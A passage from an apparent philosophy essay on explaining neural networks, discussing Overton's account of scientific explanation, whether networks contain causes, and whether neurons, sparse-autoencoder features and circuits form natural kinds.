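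The Prolog explanation is also simpler than what the solver does. A solver starts with the question and searches backward for rules that could answer it. If a rule fails, the solver goes back and tries another. Tuckey and colleagues describe only the finished proof. They restrict the example to programs without variables or negation, and to proofs in which the solver never has to go back. If someone flipped both switches, so that the top one was down and the bottom one up, the solver would try the first lamp rule, fail, and move on to the second, but the example has no relation to represent the failed attempt.

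Most people who ask why the lamp is on don't need to know about the failed attempt, though someone trying to find out why the program is slow might. Tuckey and colleagues conclude that an explanation need not follow the system's computation exactly, but they don't say how much it can differ. For the neural network, they stayed close to the actual computation, and the answers were faithful but unmanageable.

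### Comparison with explanations in science

Both examples use entity-entity and model-entity explanations. In Overton's sample of 85 scientific explanations, only 8 are entity-entity and 2 are model-entity, compared with 24 that are model-kind. The examples differ from the sample partly because scientists and users ask different questions. A biologist writing for *Science* wants to explain the clocks of cyanobacteria in general, while a person using a classifier wants to know about one image.

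But users may also have general questions, such as why networks of a certain design tend to confuse 4s with 9s. The natural answer would be a model-kind explanation, which the program can't give because it doesn't allow questions about kinds. Overton conceded that the account might not apply to explanations in computer science at all, so the comparison can't show which forms an AI explanation should take.

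The model-entity form also skips the kind. The thesis *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) restates Overton's account, which requires every level between the model and the entity. Here the kind is neurons in a certain position, which the equation describes and to which this neuron belongs. Tuckey and colleagues left this step implicit, as scientists often do, though their search depends on it.

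### Limits of the framework

Tuckey and colleagues acknowledge that a designer has to write every type of entity-entity relation by hand. They point out that a program could generate the relations from the models, since the equation for a neuron already includes everything that affects it. That would save work, but it would produce the same 1,568 links. They think the main difficulty is deciding how to divide a system into relations and models.

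The program also has no theories, and users can't ask for an explanation of a model. In the conversation about the falling ball, the teacher's second answer appealed to the law of gravity. The program can't give that kind of answer because its explanations stop at the equation.

The example also omits training, although Tuckey and colleagues list its equations among the possible models. None of the three relations for the digit classifier has a parameter as its explanandum, so if a user asks why a weight is 1.5, the search finds nothing. The weight has that value because of the training examples and the procedure that adjusted it, and many users may find this more interesting than what the example does explain.

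Tuckey and colleagues did not test the program on users. They say that their assumption about ordinary people and scientific explanations needs evidence, and that someone can know every step of a network's algorithm without understanding its output or trusting it.

Little later work seems to build directly on the framework, but some projects address problems it left open. Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024), in *iLLuMinaTE*, addressed selection. They started with networks that use 45 measures of a student's behavior, such as study habits and video use, to predict whether the student will pass an online course. They used existing techniques to estimate which measures mattered most to a prediction. A language model then chose among those measures according to a theory from philosophy or social science, and turned its choices into advice. In one set of instructions, they told the model to prefer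 causes that were unusual, recent and within the student's control.

Swamy and colleagues summarize Overton's account in an appendix, but they took their selection rules from other theories. In a study, 114 university students preferred the new explanations to standard ones about 90% of the time. The new explanations were also worded differently and gave practical suggestions, so it's unclear how much of the preference was due to better selection.

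*Tell me more* (2024) is closer to Tuckey and colleagues' idea of a conversation. It describes a dialogue in which users can follow up on an explanation to clarify it, verify it or replace it with another. The program for the digit classifier has no equivalent way to replace an explanation. A user who doesn't understand the stock sentence about a pixel can only ask for the equation or move on to another pixel with the same sentence.

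## Entities: what exactly is being explained

Tuckey and colleagues treat a network as an entity and identify it by its weights at the moment of a prediction. But "the network" can refer to several things, and the answer to a question about it may depend on which one is meant.

### Architecture, weights, copy and run

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, describe a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital trained to read mammograms. It sorts breast tissue into four grades: fatty, scattered, heterogeneous and dense. At least four things could be the entity in this case:

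| Candidate | In the mammogram example | A question about it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture: the arrangement of neurons and connections, without the numbers | ResNet-18, an 18-layer design for classifying images | Why does this design suit images? |
| Weights: the numbers that training produced, including the biases | The numbers that came from training on 41,479 mammograms | Why does this network confuse two of the grades? |
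| Copy: the architecture and weights stored on a particular machine | The copy on a computer in the clinic | Why does it disagree with the copy in the next room? |
| Run: one input passing through one copy | The processing of one patient's scan on one afternoon | Why did it return "dense" for her? |

If two copies of the same weights give different outputs for the same image, neither the image nor the weights can explain the difference, and the place to look is a corrupted file or a faulty chip. The explanation can also lie outside the network, for example if other software crops the image badly beforehand. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by using "AI model" for the architecture and trained parameters, and "AI system" for the model plus other components such as an interface.

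A copy is harder to define when the network runs a popular chatbot. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report that a single conversation may pass through servers in New York, Texas and California, while one processor handles many conversations at once. They want to know which entity, if any, has a mind, but their distinction between physical and virtual instances is also useful for explanation. A physical instance is a piece of hardware running the network, and a virtual instance is the network as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation. If a chatbot's tenth reply contradicts its third, the thread is probably the right thing to examine, since different processors may have handled the two replies.

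Chatbots also choose each word by a random draw from probabilities the network computes. The weights and the conversation so far may explain why a word had a 30% chance, but the draw that selected it is part of one particular run of the system.

### Weights as both kind and entity

A set of weights is an instance of its architecture, one of many ways to fill in the design. But the weights also have instances of their own, which are their copies. If one copy responds to a scan in a certain way, every other copy should too, including copies that nobody has made yet. Overton defines a kind by this ability to support claims about new instances. Similarly, an edition of *Hamlet* is one of many editions of the play and has thousands of copies of its own. The weights are therefore an entity when we compare them with other weights, and a kind when we compare their copies with each other.

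Overton points out that scientists measure entities rather than kinds. This favors treating a model's weights as a kind, because an engineer who records an activation is reading the memory of a particular copy of the model during a particular run.

Copies are unusually similar instances. Unlike two stars of the same kind, which can differ in mass, two intact copies contain exactly the same numbers, so a result from one normally holds for all of them. The difference between the weights and a copy is therefore easy to ignore, but it matters a great deal to whether networks contain causes.

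### An argument that networks contain no causes

Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, argues that causal explanations do not strictly apply to neural networks or other machine-learning systems. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Causal explanation requires concrete things, which exist at particular places and times.
2. Machine-learning systems are abstract mathematical objects.
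3. Therefore, strictly speaking, machine-learning systems contain no causes.

Buijsman largely takes the first premise for granted and gives two reasons for the second. The first is that training fits a mathematical function to examples, and many explanation tools analyze that function. One tool, for example, highlights the pixels where a small change in brightness would change the output most. The second is that networks are software, which several recent philosophers regard as abstract. Buijsman accepts that causal processes occur in the chips that run a network, but doesn't think they are what people want explained.

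Páez's *Axe the X in XAI* reaches a similar conclusion in reply to Erasmus and colleagues, who call a network's operations causal processes in Salmon's sense. Páez calls this description "purely analogical" because neurons pass each other numbers rather than physical quantities. An analogy may help someone understand a network, but Páez holds that it cannot be a scientific explanation because it is not a true description. Páez agrees that the hardware contains real causes, but sees no way to match them to the network's mathematical operations. Citing Juan Durán, Páez adds that each run uses different physical parts of the computer.

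### Is a network a mathematical object?

The first premise is plausible. The XOR function gives 1 for the input (1, 0), and nobody can make it give 0. Someone who changes the last weight of the small XOR network from -2 to -1.5 replaces the function with a different one. But a copy of the network can change, since after the edit the same file on the same disk produces 0.5 for the input (1, 1) instead of 0.

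Buijsman's first reason for the second premise is weaker, because a function also describes the swing of a pendulum, and pendulums are not abstract. But the two cases differ in what people correct when something doesn't match, which is how the philosopher Raymond Turner distinguishes models from specifications, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. If a pendulum departs from its equation, a physicist corrects the equation, whereas if a computer multiplies by 1.9 where the weight is 2, an engineer repairs the computer. The weights are therefore a specification for each copy, which is a good reason not to identify the network with any one copy.

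It still doesn't follow that the network is the function. Swapping h1 and h2 in the XOR network, along with their weights, gives a different list of weights but the same function. Someone who asks what h2 does wants to know about the steps of the calculation as well as its result. Buijsman could reply that the steps are abstract too, which leads to the second reason, about software.

The philosophers Buijsman discusses disagree about what software is. Timothy Colburn calls it a "concrete abstraction" because it needs both a language to describe it and a machine to run it. Irmak, in *Software is an Abstract Artifact*, objects that nothing can be both concrete and abstract if concrete things are in space and time and abstract things are not. Buijsman also finds Colburn's position hard to make sense of.

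Irmak compares software to a piece of music. Switching off a computer ends one execution of Windows 7, and breaking a disc destroys one copy, but Windows 7 survives. Irmak concludes that software is abstract, but not a mathematical object like an algorithm. On this view, algorithms are eternal, while people create software and may eventually lose it. Irmak also argues that Windows 7 stayed the same software when updates changed its algorithm. By that standard, a network could remain the same entity after retraining, whereas Tuckey and colleagues would count the retrained network as a new one.

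William Duncan defines a program as a specification made of instructions that a physical machine can read. Weights fit this definition fairly well, although nobody wrote them as instructions. A machine that follows them correctly has not malfunctioned in Duncan's sense, even if it labels a fox as a cat.

Giuseppe Primiero describes six levels of a computational system: the programmer's intention, the specification, the algorithm, the programming language, the machine code and the physical execution. Buijsman takes this as further support for the view that software is abstract. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Primiero holds that the whole hierarchy, including the physical level, defines a computational system, rather than any single level.

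### The running copy

Even if software is abstract, each run of it is a concrete event. Irmak calls an execution "a kind of physical process" and a copy a set of physical dispositions in a computer. The clinic's computer returns "dense" for a patient's scan at a particular place and time. If that event is what we want to explain, Buijsman's conclusion about the abstract system doesn't rule out a causal explanation.

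An engineer can also intervene on a running copy. Suppose the small XOR network is processing the input (1, 1), and she overwrites h2 with 0 before the computer calculates the output. The output becomes 2 instead of 0. Her edit changes the physical state of the computer's memory, which changes what appears on the screen.

Buijsman answers that people want to understand the function, which is the same on every machine, rather than the chip. This is often true, but an explanation can leave out physical details and still be causal. For example, Rust and colleagues explained shifts in the bacterial clock by the concentration of ADP, without tracking individual molecules. Erasmus and colleagues similarly suggest stopping at neurons and connections unless something suggests that a classification depends on the hardware.

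Páez's point about matching causes to operations also seems too strong. A computer must keep track of where it has stored each number to use it in the next step. The location may differ from run to run, but software can look it up in each run.

The difference between a copy and the abstract system matters most when the copy malfunctions. Buijsman says the two give the same answers as long as the code has no bugs and the hardware works properly, and he takes this condition as a reason to distinguish them. Suppose a memory fault makes the clinic's copy return "fatty" for a scan that the weights should classify as "dense". The fault explains this answer, but nothing about the function does, because the function gives "dense".

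Two computers that are both working properly can give slightly different results, because they round numbers and may add them in different orders. For example, a machine might keep three significant digits and add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds them in that order, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A difference like this could decide between two labels that are almost tied. Buijsman could add the rounding rule and the order of addition to the specification, but the abstract system would then have to include details that vary between machines.

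### Explanation without causes

Buijsman proposes explaining networks by keeping the "what if things had been different" questions of Woodward's account and dropping the requirement that the answers describe causes. Grimsley had also favored non-causal explanations in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, but argued that they were needed because deep networks are too complex for anyone to change one neuron cleanly. Buijsman's case doesn't depend on that claim, which is doubtful because a program can set a single neuron to any value.

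Asking what would have been different is awkward in mathematics, since 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020) suggested considering impossible worlds as well as possible ones. On their view, "if A had been true, B would have been true" holds if some world with both A and B is closer to ours than any world with A but not B, even if all these worlds are impossible.

Many questions about a network can be answered from its mathematical function alone. The XOR function gives 0 for (1, 1) and 1 for (1, 0), so a person who wonders what a different input would have done can look it up in the table. But if both inputs are 1, the hidden unit h2 must equal 1, so "what if h2 had been 0?" describes a mathematical impossibility unless the equation for h2 changes. In a running copy of the network, a person can set h2 to 0 by editing memory.

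Buijsman also applies this approach to training. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin because their training photographs showed mostly people with lighter skin. Making the photographs more representative greatly reduced the gap. The choice of training photographs therefore explains why the system computes one function rather than another.

Woodward gives four conditions for an intervention, I, that changes X in order to test its effect on Y. Buijsman goes through them with the word "cause" removed:

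| Woodward's condition | Without "cause" | When X is the input x2 and Y is the output y |
|---|---|---|
| I causes X | The imagined change gives X a new value | Set x2 to 1 |
| I overrides the other causes of X | X no longer depends on anything else | Ignore whatever normally supplies x2 |
| I affects Y only through X | The change makes a difference to Y only through X | y changes only because the equations use the new x2 |
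| I is independent of other causes of Y | The change is unrelated to other parts of the system that make a difference to Y | Choose x2 without regard to x1 |

The last condition is easy to break by accident. Someone who always sets x2 equal to x1 will get an output of 0 every time and may wrongly conclude that x2 makes no difference. Buijsman argues that networks can meet all four revised conditions, but this leaves the problem of direction.

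### The flagpole and its shadow

When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-meter flagpole casts a 10-meter shadow on level ground. Anyone who knows the angle can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But the height explains the shadow's length, not the reverse, because the height is the cause. Cutting the pole in half would shorten the shadow to 5 meters, but shortening the shadow by shining a lamp on its end wouldn't change the pole's height.

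Equations alone don't have this direction. In the XOR network, y = h1 - 2\*h2 can be rearranged as h1 = y + 2\*h2. For the input (1, 1), the second equation correctly gives h1 = 0 + 2 = 2, but the output doesn't explain the activation of an earlier neuron. Buijsman points out that people can sometimes work out a network's training data from the network, but this doesn't explain the data either.

Baron and colleagues, as well as Jansson and Saatsi, suggest that the explanans fixes the explanandum but not the other way around. The input (1, 0) fixes the XOR output at 1, while an output of 1 could have come from (1, 0) or (0, 1). Buijsman follows the philosopher Marc Lange in rejecting this solution, because adding details can remove the uncertainty. For example, some explanation tools search for the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output. Starting from (1, 1), changing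 either input would make the XOR output 1. If the tool counts a change to x1 as larger than a change to x2, then (1, 0) is the closest alternative, so if the output had been 1, the input would have been (1, 0). The flagpole is a simpler counterexample, since at a given angle of the sun each shadow length goes with exactly one height.

Buijsman instead infers the causal direction from how computers execute programs. Any computer running the XOR network calculates h1 and h2 before y. Changing an input can therefore change h1, h2 and y, but overwriting y doesn't change the input.

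The order of a program's steps is not enough by itself to give explanations a direction. A barometer falls before a storm without explaining it, and a computer may calculate h1 before h2 even though h2 does not depend on h1. The program's use of h1 to calculate y is more relevant. It is part of the program's instructions however anyone rearranges the equation, so it may give Buijsman's explanations a direction without causes. But Buijsman also proposes to "rely on the asymmetry of causation" in the computers that run the program. If explanations get their direction from that asymmetry, they depend partly on the causes in running copies of the program, and there is less reason to leave those causes out.

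### Explanations by constraint

Buijsman's view is most convincing for explanations that don't depend on any particular run. The mammogram network agreed with experts on 77% of scans when it chose among the four grades, and on 87% when it chose between dense and non-dense. If the two-way answers come from merging the four grades, agreement could not have fallen, because whenever the network and the expert choose the same grade, they also agree on whether the tissue is dense.

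Following Lange, Buijsman calls cases like this explanations by constraint. One of Buijsman's examples is a conflict between definitions of fairness, which Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016. Suppose 20 of 100 women and 10 of 100 men carry a disease, and a test correctly identifies 90% of carriers and 90% of non-carriers in both groups. The test is equally accurate for both groups, but it flags 26 women (18 carriers and 8 non-carriers) and only 18 men (9 of each). No choice of weights can avoid this, except in a useless test that flags carriers and non-carriers at the same rate.

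These explanations do not describe one step happening before another, so the order of execution can't give them a direction. Buijsman accepts this and concludes that different non-causal explanations probably get their direction from different sources.

### What would change in practice

If Buijsman is right, researchers could keep using most of the same tools. They would still change inputs, overwrite neurons and retrain networks, but they would describe the results as dependence rather than causation. Overton's account already allows for dependence that isn't causal, so Tuckey and colleagues could keep most of their framework. But they could treat a prediction as a physical phenomenon only if they made clear that they were explaining a run.

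Researchers would also have to treat an experiment on one copy as evidence about the abstract system, and check that the copy was working properly. Someone investigating a wrong diagnosis could start by running the same scan on a second machine with the same weights. If the second machine gave a different answer, she would need to examine the clinic's computer, including which file it had loaded. If the answers matched, a fault in that computer would be unlikely, and she could continue on any other copy.

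## Kinds: what the parts of a network have in common

Copies of a network have identical parameters, but two neurons in the same network usually do not, and neither do two networks trained separately. To apply what they learn about one neuron or network to another, researchers need a reason to think the two are alike in the relevant way. In Overton's account, the reason is that they belong to the same kind.

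### What a kind is for

Overton uses mice to explain the difference between a kind and a collection. If we learn that an animal is a mouse, we can infer that it is warm-blooded and has a spine, fur and two eyes. If we then learn that it belongs to a certain collection of mice, we know very little more. Scientists often mark the difference by verb tense, using the past tense for what happened to the sample in the test tube and the present tense for what the compound does.

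Philosophers have traditionally expected natural kinds to support such inferences and to appear in laws of nature. Overton relaxes the second requirement, so *Homo sapiens* counts as a kind even though evolution might never have produced humans and some claims about humans have exceptions. Kinds can have sub-kinds. For example, *Darwinopterus* is a kind of pterosaur, and paleontologists used evidence about its two sexes to support a claim about pterosaurs in general.

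The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed an explanation for why these inferences work despite the exceptions. He defined a natural kind as a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Mice resemble each other because they inherit similar genes and breed with one another. No single property is essential, so a hairless mouse is still a mouse. The contents of a kitchen drawer also occur together, but they aren't a natural kind because no mechanism would produce the same mixture in another drawer.

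### Neurons

"Neuron" is a kind because programmers made it one. Every neuron in the small XOR network's middle layer applies ReLU to a weighted sum, so we know that a new neuron of this type will never have a negative activation, and that doubling its weights and bias would double its activation. These inferences never fail, but they don't tell us what the neuron is for.

In the XOR network, h1 and h2 have the same input weights, but h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 cancels the count when both are on. Tuckey and colleagues allow each position in the architecture to be treated as its own kind. That would separate these two neurons, but it wouldn't tell us what neurons in the same positions do in another network. Another XOR network could have the same two neurons in the opposite order, and in the alternative version given earlier, h1 is active only when x1 is on and x2 is off.

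A kind defined by its role would be more informative. Suppose we call a neuron a "both-detector" if its activation is above 0 only when both inputs are 1. If we find one in a new two-neuron XOR network whose other neuron counts inputs as h1 does, we can predict that the weight from the both-detector to the output is negative, because nothing else could bring the output for (1, 1) back down to 0.

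Researchers have looked for neurons with clear roles in large networks too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, describes an ideal case. A neuron for "blue" would activate strongly at the word "blue" and stay near zero elsewhere, and changing its activation would push the output toward or away from blue things. But many real neurons respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated, and changing them affects behavior connected with each one. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

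One possible reason is that a network represents more properties than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition. Imagine a layer with two neurons and three properties that the network needs to keep track of:

| Property of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| It is a legal document | 1 | 0 |
| It is in French | 0 | 1 |
| It is a recipe | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Neuron 1 responds to legal documents and recipes, and neuron 2 responds to French and recipes. Each property still has its own direction, meaning its own ratio of activations across the two neurons. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large networks, and that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them to represent each property separately. Whatever the cause, a high activation in a polysemantic neuron can indicate different properties in different texts.

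### Features

Because of polysemantic neurons, many researchers now study features instead, but they define the word differently. In an example from Páez, features are inputs that somebody chose, such as the income and credit history on which a bank trains a network. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for interpretable properties of the input that the network computes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as any subspace of the activations (a line, a plane or its equivalent in more dimensions) and leaves open whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a feature to predict the presence of some concept and to affect what the network does with that concept.

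These definitions pick out different kinds. Joshi and colleagues' definition would make the recipe direction in the table a feature of any layer with two neurons, whatever the network had learned. Like "neuron", this is a kind by construction, and knowing that something belongs to it tells us very little. On Barez and colleagues' definition, calling a direction a feature for "blue" implies that it will respond to blue things in new texts and that suppressing it will change how the network treats them. Either prediction could be false, which makes this kind more useful but harder to establish. Joshi and colleagues warn that results from different papers are hard to compare when a word like "feature" stands for different quantities.

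### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It turns each list of activations x into a longer list f, most of whose values are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

```
f     = ReLU(W_enc * x + b_enc)
x_hat = W_dec * f + b_dec
loss  = |x - x_hat|^2 + λ * (sum of f)
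```

Leask and colleagues call each position in f a latent. Each latent has a fixed direction in W_dec, and its value in f sets how much of that direction goes into the rebuilt activations. Training reduces the loss, which is the error in rebuilding x plus λ times a penalty for using latents. Another common design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest values in f. After training, researchers read the texts on which a latent is most active and try to describe what those texts have in common.

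The penalty matters because the same activations can often be rebuilt in more than one way. In the earlier table, the activations (0.6, 0.8) could mean a recipe at full strength, or a legal document at 0.6 combined with French at 0.8. The penalty is 1 for the first option and 1.4 for the second, so it favors "recipe", which is correct if the text is a recipe.

The same arithmetic can also favor a latent that matches no separate property in the network. Suppose that the network represents only color and shape, with neuron 1 standing for blue and neuron 2 for square, and that a picture of a blue square produces (0.6, 0.8). A latent for "blue square" would again lower the sparsity penalty from 1.4 to 1, so an autoencoder with room for it would tend to add one. Leask and colleagues give a similar example with three colors and three shapes. A small autoencoder might learn six latents, one for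 each color and shape, while a large one might learn nine, one for each combination.

### Are the latents the right units?

Some researchers hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find a network's true features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (the units cannot be broken down further). They tested completeness and atomicity, mostly on GPT-2 Small, an early text-predicting network from OpenAI. They trained autoencoders for it with 768 to 98,304 latents.

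Researchers tested whether a smaller autoencoder was complete by adding latents from a larger one. A drop in error meant that the new latent carried information the smaller autoencoder had missed, while a rise meant that the smaller one already had that information and was now counting it twice. To sort latents quickly, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. Latents whose similarity to every latent in the smaller autoencoder was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. Of the 1,536 latents in one autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart among the 768 in the next size down. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder did noticeably worse on text containing it.

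A second autoencoder was trained on the directions of 49,152 latents to test whether they were atomic or combinations of something simpler. It approximated each direction using about four of its own 2,304 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein was broken down into latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the second autoencoder accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, so it missed much of what distinguishes the latents.

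Latents can still be instances of kinds despite both results. Water is a kind even though it is made of hydrogen and oxygen. Chemists in 1800 had an incomplete list of elements, but oxygen was on it. Leask and colleagues' results are evidence against there being one correct list of basic units for an autoencoder to find. For explanation, it matters more whether someone else looking for the same latent would find it again.

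### Training the autoencoder again

To test this, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small text-predicting network, using the same text in the same order. The only difference was the random seed, which sets the autoencoder's starting weights. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents. Paulo and Belrose paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing that maximized average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if its two latents matched closely in both the direction that activates the latent and the direction it writes.

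Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% were for an autoencoder with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a much larger network from Meta. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia network, about 35% of each autoencoder's latents appeared in none of the other eight.

The unshared latents were harder to interpret on average, but some had clear meanings. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest partner in the other autoencoder activated on fragments of words, often in languages other than English. Paulo and Belrose scored each description by how well it distinguished texts that activated the latent from texts that did not, and the description of the Supreme Court latent scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent therefore supports predictions about new text, at least in this network with this autoencoder,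 but a researcher who started from a different seed might never find it.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent in one autoencoder had a close match in the others. About 52% of latents reappeared at least 95% of the time, and about 10% reappeared no more than 5% of the time. Latents seem more reproducible here than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the network was different, the autoencoders were half the size of those for Pythia, and latents had to match only in the direction they write.

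Removing the stable latents, the ones that kept reappearing, damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of unstable latents, compared with 11% of stable latents. Descriptions of stable latents were more likely to mention phrases or grammatical roles.

More training did not get rid of the unstable latents, whose share leveled off at around 8%. Autoencoders with the penalty shown above had under 1% unstable latents, compared with about 10% for TopK autoencoders that used a similar number of latents at a time. But the autoencoders with the penalty explained 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, against 89% for TopK. How many latents recur therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Agreement between autoencoders doesn't guarantee that they are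 right, because if the penalty favors a "blue square" latent, every autoencoder with that penalty may find one.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable latents, as a group, covered much the same region of GPT-2's activations from one autoencoder to the next, even though the individual directions changed. This suggests the latents were not just noise. Different sets of directions can span the same plane, and to see whether this could produce instability, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. In such a case, the plane is a better candidate for a kind than any of the directions in it. Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all unstable latents in real networks arise this way.

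They also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Many latents still had descriptions that scored well, but very few reappeared across seeds. A good description is therefore weak evidence that a latent belongs to a kind, and reappearance is a better test.

A latent's failure to reappear is harder to interpret. Joshi and colleagues point out that such evidence shows what a method can recover, not what exists. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetized, that look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Autoencoders that learn different latents could all be missing a feature that a different method would find every time.

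All of these experiments also repeat a measurement on one network. This shows whether the measurement is reliable, but researchers would have to test other networks to learn whether the result is typical.

### Circuits in different networks

A circuit is a part of a network's computation, made up of some of the network's components or features and the connections that carry information between them. Each circuit belongs to one network, so a type of circuit is a useful kind only if the same arrangement appears in other networks. The two XOR networks show that it might not, because they reach identical answers by different calculations.

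Universality is the idea that separately trained networks develop similar features and circuits. Barez and colleagues trace it partly to a 2020 article by Chris Olah and colleagues, who were studying image classifiers. Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version, in which networks come to use the same procedures, from a strong version, in which their activations also converge on a common form. They find support for the weak version in patterns that recur across networks and tasks. The evidence for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between activations, and recent studies have found those results fragile.

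To check the weak version, researchers would normally have to work out each network's procedure and then compare the procedures. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether two networks use the same procedure without first working out what it is. Sun and Toneva make variants of each network by altering components that play no part in the task, which should leave the procedure unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more similar to its own variant's or to the other network's. If the two networks use different procedures, its own variant should be closer every time, which gives a score of 0. If they use the same procedure, its own variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score of 1.

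Sun and Toneva first tested the method on networks whose procedures they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures, four that sorted the list and two that counted, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same procedure had high similarity scores. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against each other on average, while sorting and counting scored 0.01. The method picked up degrees of similarity, which fits Overton's view that kinds can have sub-kinds.

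They then compared how GPT-2 and Pythia networks of several sizes complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this task in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one across the Pythia networks. Sun and Toneva's scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them. If this is right, researchers could study the procedure in Pythia 160M and apply what they learn to Pythia 2.8B, which is more than 15 times as large.

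This is the best evidence here for a kind that extends beyond a single network, but it has weaknesses. The method alters the components that don't matter for the task, so someone must already have located the circuit of components that do. The GPT-2 and Pythia families use different procedures, but they also differ in other ways, including the text they were trained on, and these differences could lower the score between them even if the procedure were the same. The tests with known answers make this less likely, since the networks sharing a procedure had a variety of architectures. Two pairings across the families also scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva do not know why.

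On Boyd's account, if the Pythia networks form a kind, something should explain why they share a procedure. The obvious explanation is their training, since they learned from the same collection of text and have similar designs. Researchers could test this by training a network with Pythia's design on different text. If it used GPT-2's procedure, the text would explain why the Pythia networks share theirs, and results from Pythia should apply only to networks trained on similar text.

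### Kinds in networks and kinds in the world

Páez objects that the features used to train a network need not correspond to natural kinds, or to anything outside the network's inputs. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, is probably an exception, but Páez thinks that most features make sense only in a particular context of use. Páez uses this objection to argue that networks lack the generality of scientific laws. The objection is about features that people supply, but it applies at least as well to features that a network learns.

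One reply is that something can be a kind within networks without being one anywhere else. Suppose a hospital puts a metal marker on the X-rays it takes in its intensive care unit, where many patients have pneumonia. Networks trained on those X-rays might learn to detect the marker and count it as evidence of pneumonia. "X-ray with a marker" is not a medical kind. But if networks consistently learned this feature, doctors could predict that a new network trained on these images would learn it too, and would overdiagnose pneumonia if another unit began using the markers. The feature would support inferences about new instances, as Overton requires, and the training images would be the mechanism that Boyd requires. *Homo sapiens* is a kind even though it resulted from accidents of evolution, so depending on one hospital's habits would not disqualify the feature.

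Such a kind need not have a name in any human language. Barez and colleagues allow for machine-specific concepts, which a network uses consistently across many inputs but people have no natural way to describe. Someone could still recognize such a concept in a second network by what activates it and what changes when it is removed.

The reply works only for features that recur. If only one network learned the marker, by chance, the feature could explain that network's mistakes, but doctors would have no reason to expect the same mistakes from other networks. Recurrence also cannot show that a feature matches something in the world, since every network in the hospital example learns the marker. To show that a feature inside AlphaFold corresponds to a real kind of protein structure, researchers would have to compare the feature with proteins.

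## Causal links between the parts of a network

An engineer who says that a neuron caused a classifier to return "cat" could mean that the neuron took part in the computation, that it passed on a signal that reached the output, or that the label would have changed if the neuron's activation had been different. Tuckey and colleagues' program for the digit classifier represents only the weakest of these relations, that one neuron "participated in the computation" of another.

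According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, philosophers who agree that explanations should describe mechanisms are divided about what causation is. Some emphasize the transmission of marks, for example, and others emphasize counterfactual dependence, which means roughly that the effect would not have happened without the cause.

### Passing on a signal

Before turning to conserved quantities, Salmon defined a causal process as one that can carry a mark, which is a local change that persists. A thrown baseball is a causal process because a scuff the pitcher makes with sandpaper stays on the ball as it flies. A spot of light sweeping across a wall is not a causal process, because a red filter held over one patch of the wall turns the spot red only at that patch.

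However, the mark test wrongly classes some shadows as causal processes. During the morning, the edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow crosses the midpoint between the Opera House and the Harbour Bridge. It then gains the new property of being closer to the Opera House, which seems to count as a mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* gives this as one of several counterexamples. The philosopher Phil Dowe used conserved quantities instead of marks, and Salmon accepted a similar theory in *Causality and explanation* (1997).

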